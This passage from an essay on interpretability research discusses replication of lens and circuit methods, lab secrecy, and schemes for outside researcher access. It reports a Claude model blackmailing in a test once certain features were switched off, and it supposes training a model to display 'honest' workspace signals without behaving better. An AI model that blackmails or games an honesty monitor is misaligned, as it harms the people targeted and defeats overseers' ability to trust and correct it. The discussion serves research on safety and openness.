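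Small differences in implementation can matter. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses that an individual fitted to an open model, includes notes on details its author took from Anthropic's code. Anthropic's paper describes the effect on the final layer, but the code measures it at the layer before. The code also skips the first four positions in each text. Reading the stream just before a layer instead of just after it gives a lens so similar to the correct one (cosine similarity 0.96) that the mistake looks like noise. A replicator with only the paper could easily get these details wrong and attribute the resulting errors to the model.

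A related study, which found directions for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, had no public code, according to the blog post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*. The blogger rebuilt the method for Llama 3.1 8B and reports that most of the checks succeeded, but that steering the model with the directions had the opposite of the expected effect. It is unclear whether Llama differs from Claude in this respect or the rebuilt method has a sign error.

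### Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope

Anthropic's papers describe a commercial model that outsiders can't open, whereas Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained dictionaries for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope came with no major finding about a commercial model, but it lets anyone look for circuits in a smaller relative of one and check what others have found.

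This has probably been the more useful kind of release for accumulating knowledge. Anthropic's own library relied on it for its Gemma graphs, and any sceptic can recompute the Dallas circuit in Gemma-2-2B. But outsiders can't retrain Gemma, because Google hasn't published its training data. A circuit in Gemma is also only indirect evidence about Gemini, Google's closed model, for the same reasons that apply to any surrogate.

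### Limits on publication

Some laboratories limit what they publish. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, architecture or training data, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that, according to current and former staff, Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" work about generative AI.

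The second report concerns research in general and doesn't show that Google DeepMind has held back any finding about circuits. The company's researchers still publish in the area, as Nanda's commentary on a rival's paper shows. But when a company can block papers through vetting, outsiders can't tell whether its published results are a fair sample or the ones that suited it.

### The case for secrecy

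One motive for secrecy is competition. A training recipe that was expensive to develop can be copied for almost nothing. The same applies, less strongly, to interpretability. Ameisen and colleagues say that training a cross-layer transcoder can take significant cost and effort, and a company that releases one gives its rivals the benefit for free. Dictionaries can also reveal facts about the model. A Jacobian lens is a square matrix whose side equals the width of the residual stream, so publishing Claude's lens would reveal that width.

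Security is a stronger reason to withhold weights. A company can't recall weights once people have copied them, and anyone who has them can change how the model behaves. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a scenario designed to tempt it, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched off its patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. Someone with the weights and the lens could look for other patterns that prevent harmful behavior, and remove those too.

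Publishing a monitoring method might also help people defeat it. Anthropic trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words like "honest" appeared in the model's workspace during tasks, and it behaved dishonestly less often. A less scrupulous developer might try to train a model to have these reassuring words in its workspace without behaving any better. This is a reasonable worry, but developers are the people best placed to do this, so keeping the method from the public would give little protection.

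Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives a different reason for secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports interpretability research, but points out that people who understand how models work may also see how to make them more capable. He wants researchers who reach that kind of insight to keep it private, because faster progress would leave less time to make AI safe.

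Olsson's change of architecture is a small example of how this could happen. It drew on an understanding of induction heads to let one-layer models learn from context. A much deeper understanding of how large models reason could plausibly suggest much bigger improvements. Anthropic's reflection technique, a training method, also came out of an interpretability finding, although it aims at honesty rather than capability.

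### The cost of keeping tools private

The argument from capabilities works best for insights that are both powerful and hard to find. But secrecy does not stop the laboratory that made a discovery from using it. If a company learns how to make its models reason better and tells nobody, only its competitors' progress slows. Soares's advice protects the public only if the laboratory also refrains from applying what it has learned, which commercial pressure makes unlikely.

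But sharing methods has documented benefits. Nanda writes that the Jacobian lens seems worth replicating on Gemini and that he expects it to be moderately useful for auditing the model. Anthropic's method could therefore help make a rival's closed model safer without either company releasing weights. Keeping methods secret for the sake of safety would give up that potential benefit.

Outsiders also find things that the original researchers didn't. Qwen's vocabulary contains single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean". Nanda's team noticed that the lens showed these tokens on ambiguous sentences, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". When the team steered the model away from these tokens, it more often missed the joke and explained the nutritional benefits of eggs. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a model may represent both the facts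 it is working with and the kind of processing it is about to do.

Withholding a method hinders outsiders more when the method is expensive to rebuild. Once the code is public, anyone with a few texts and some computing time can fit a Jacobian lens, and the collection *Jacobian Lens* already offers ready-made ones for specific models. Transcoders are more expensive to train, and Hanna and Ameisen attribute the scarcity of large-scale work on feature circuits to the lack of open transcoders for large models. For expensive methods like this, outsiders need the trained components as well as the code.

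On balance, the case for secrecy is strong for the weights of the most capable models, weak for interpretability code, and somewhere in between for training recipes. Companies keep recipes secret because of competition, but this benefits the public less than keeping dangerous weights private does, and it prevents outsiders from testing whether a circuit survives retraining.

### Ways to let outsiders in

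The least demanding arrangement is for outsiders to propose experiments and the laboratory's staff to run them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, did this with a draft of Anthropic's paper. They asked whether concepts enter the workspace all at once, as ideas seem to enter human consciousness, or gradually. Anthropic added an analysis of ambiguous inputs and found that the early layers represented the ambiguity and later layers settled on one reading. Another analysis found that the roughly 25 concepts in the workspace amount to about six distinct ideas.

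These exchanges improved the paper, and the two scientists published their criticisms. But Anthropic chose whom to invite and ran every experiment. Outsiders in this position can request tests, but they can't search the data for problems nobody has thought to ask about.

Structured access would go further. Researchers would send prompts and interventions to a model whose weights stay on the company's servers, and receive activations and outputs. Neuronpedia already does much of this for open models, and by August 2025 its users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs without needing their own hardware, so the approach is technically feasible. However, Anthropic's releases apply it only to open-weight models.

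If a company gave outsiders access to a closed model's activations, they could rerun published analyses and publish their own. Their findings would accumulate only if the company kept old versions of the model available. The company would also have to limit how much activation data each user could collect, because enough of it might help someone copy the model.

Employee-level access gives an outsider the same tools and data as the staff. Anthropic's fellowship programme offers something similar. Michael Hanna, a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the programme. He worked on the circuit-tracing library with Anthropic staff as mentors and wrote the planning paper with one of them. Both projects produced public results about open models, so anyone can check them.

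An outsider with this access to Claude itself could see failed attempts and dictionaries that were never published, which no other scheme allows. But such a person would normally work under the company's confidentiality rules, so what they learn may stay inside the company unless the terms guarantee a right to publish, including negative results.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having third-party evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. Their main job is to check whether a company's models and practices are safe, which they can do well without publishing anything about circuits. If they announced only that a model had passed some internal test, other researchers would learn very little about which mechanisms to look for in the next model. Evaluators could add to shared knowledge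 if they were allowed to name the method, the model version and the result, and if a second team could repeat the test.

Fully open models remove all three obstacles. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, releases its Olmo models with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers could fit the Olmo lenses to successive checkpoints to study when a workspace forms. Nobody outside Anthropic can study this in Claude. A group with enough computing power could also retrain an Olmo model from a new seed. Findings about fully open models accumulate better than findings made under any access scheme, because later researchers can always return to the same weights and data.

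The open models in these studies are generally smaller and less capable than the closed ones that people most want to understand, and the rhyme experiments suggest that some mechanisms appear only at larger scale. Laboratories could narrow this gap without releasing weights by running outsiders' published tests on their own models and reporting the results regardless of outcome. Anthropic could start with Hanna and Ameisen's couplet test, since their code is public.
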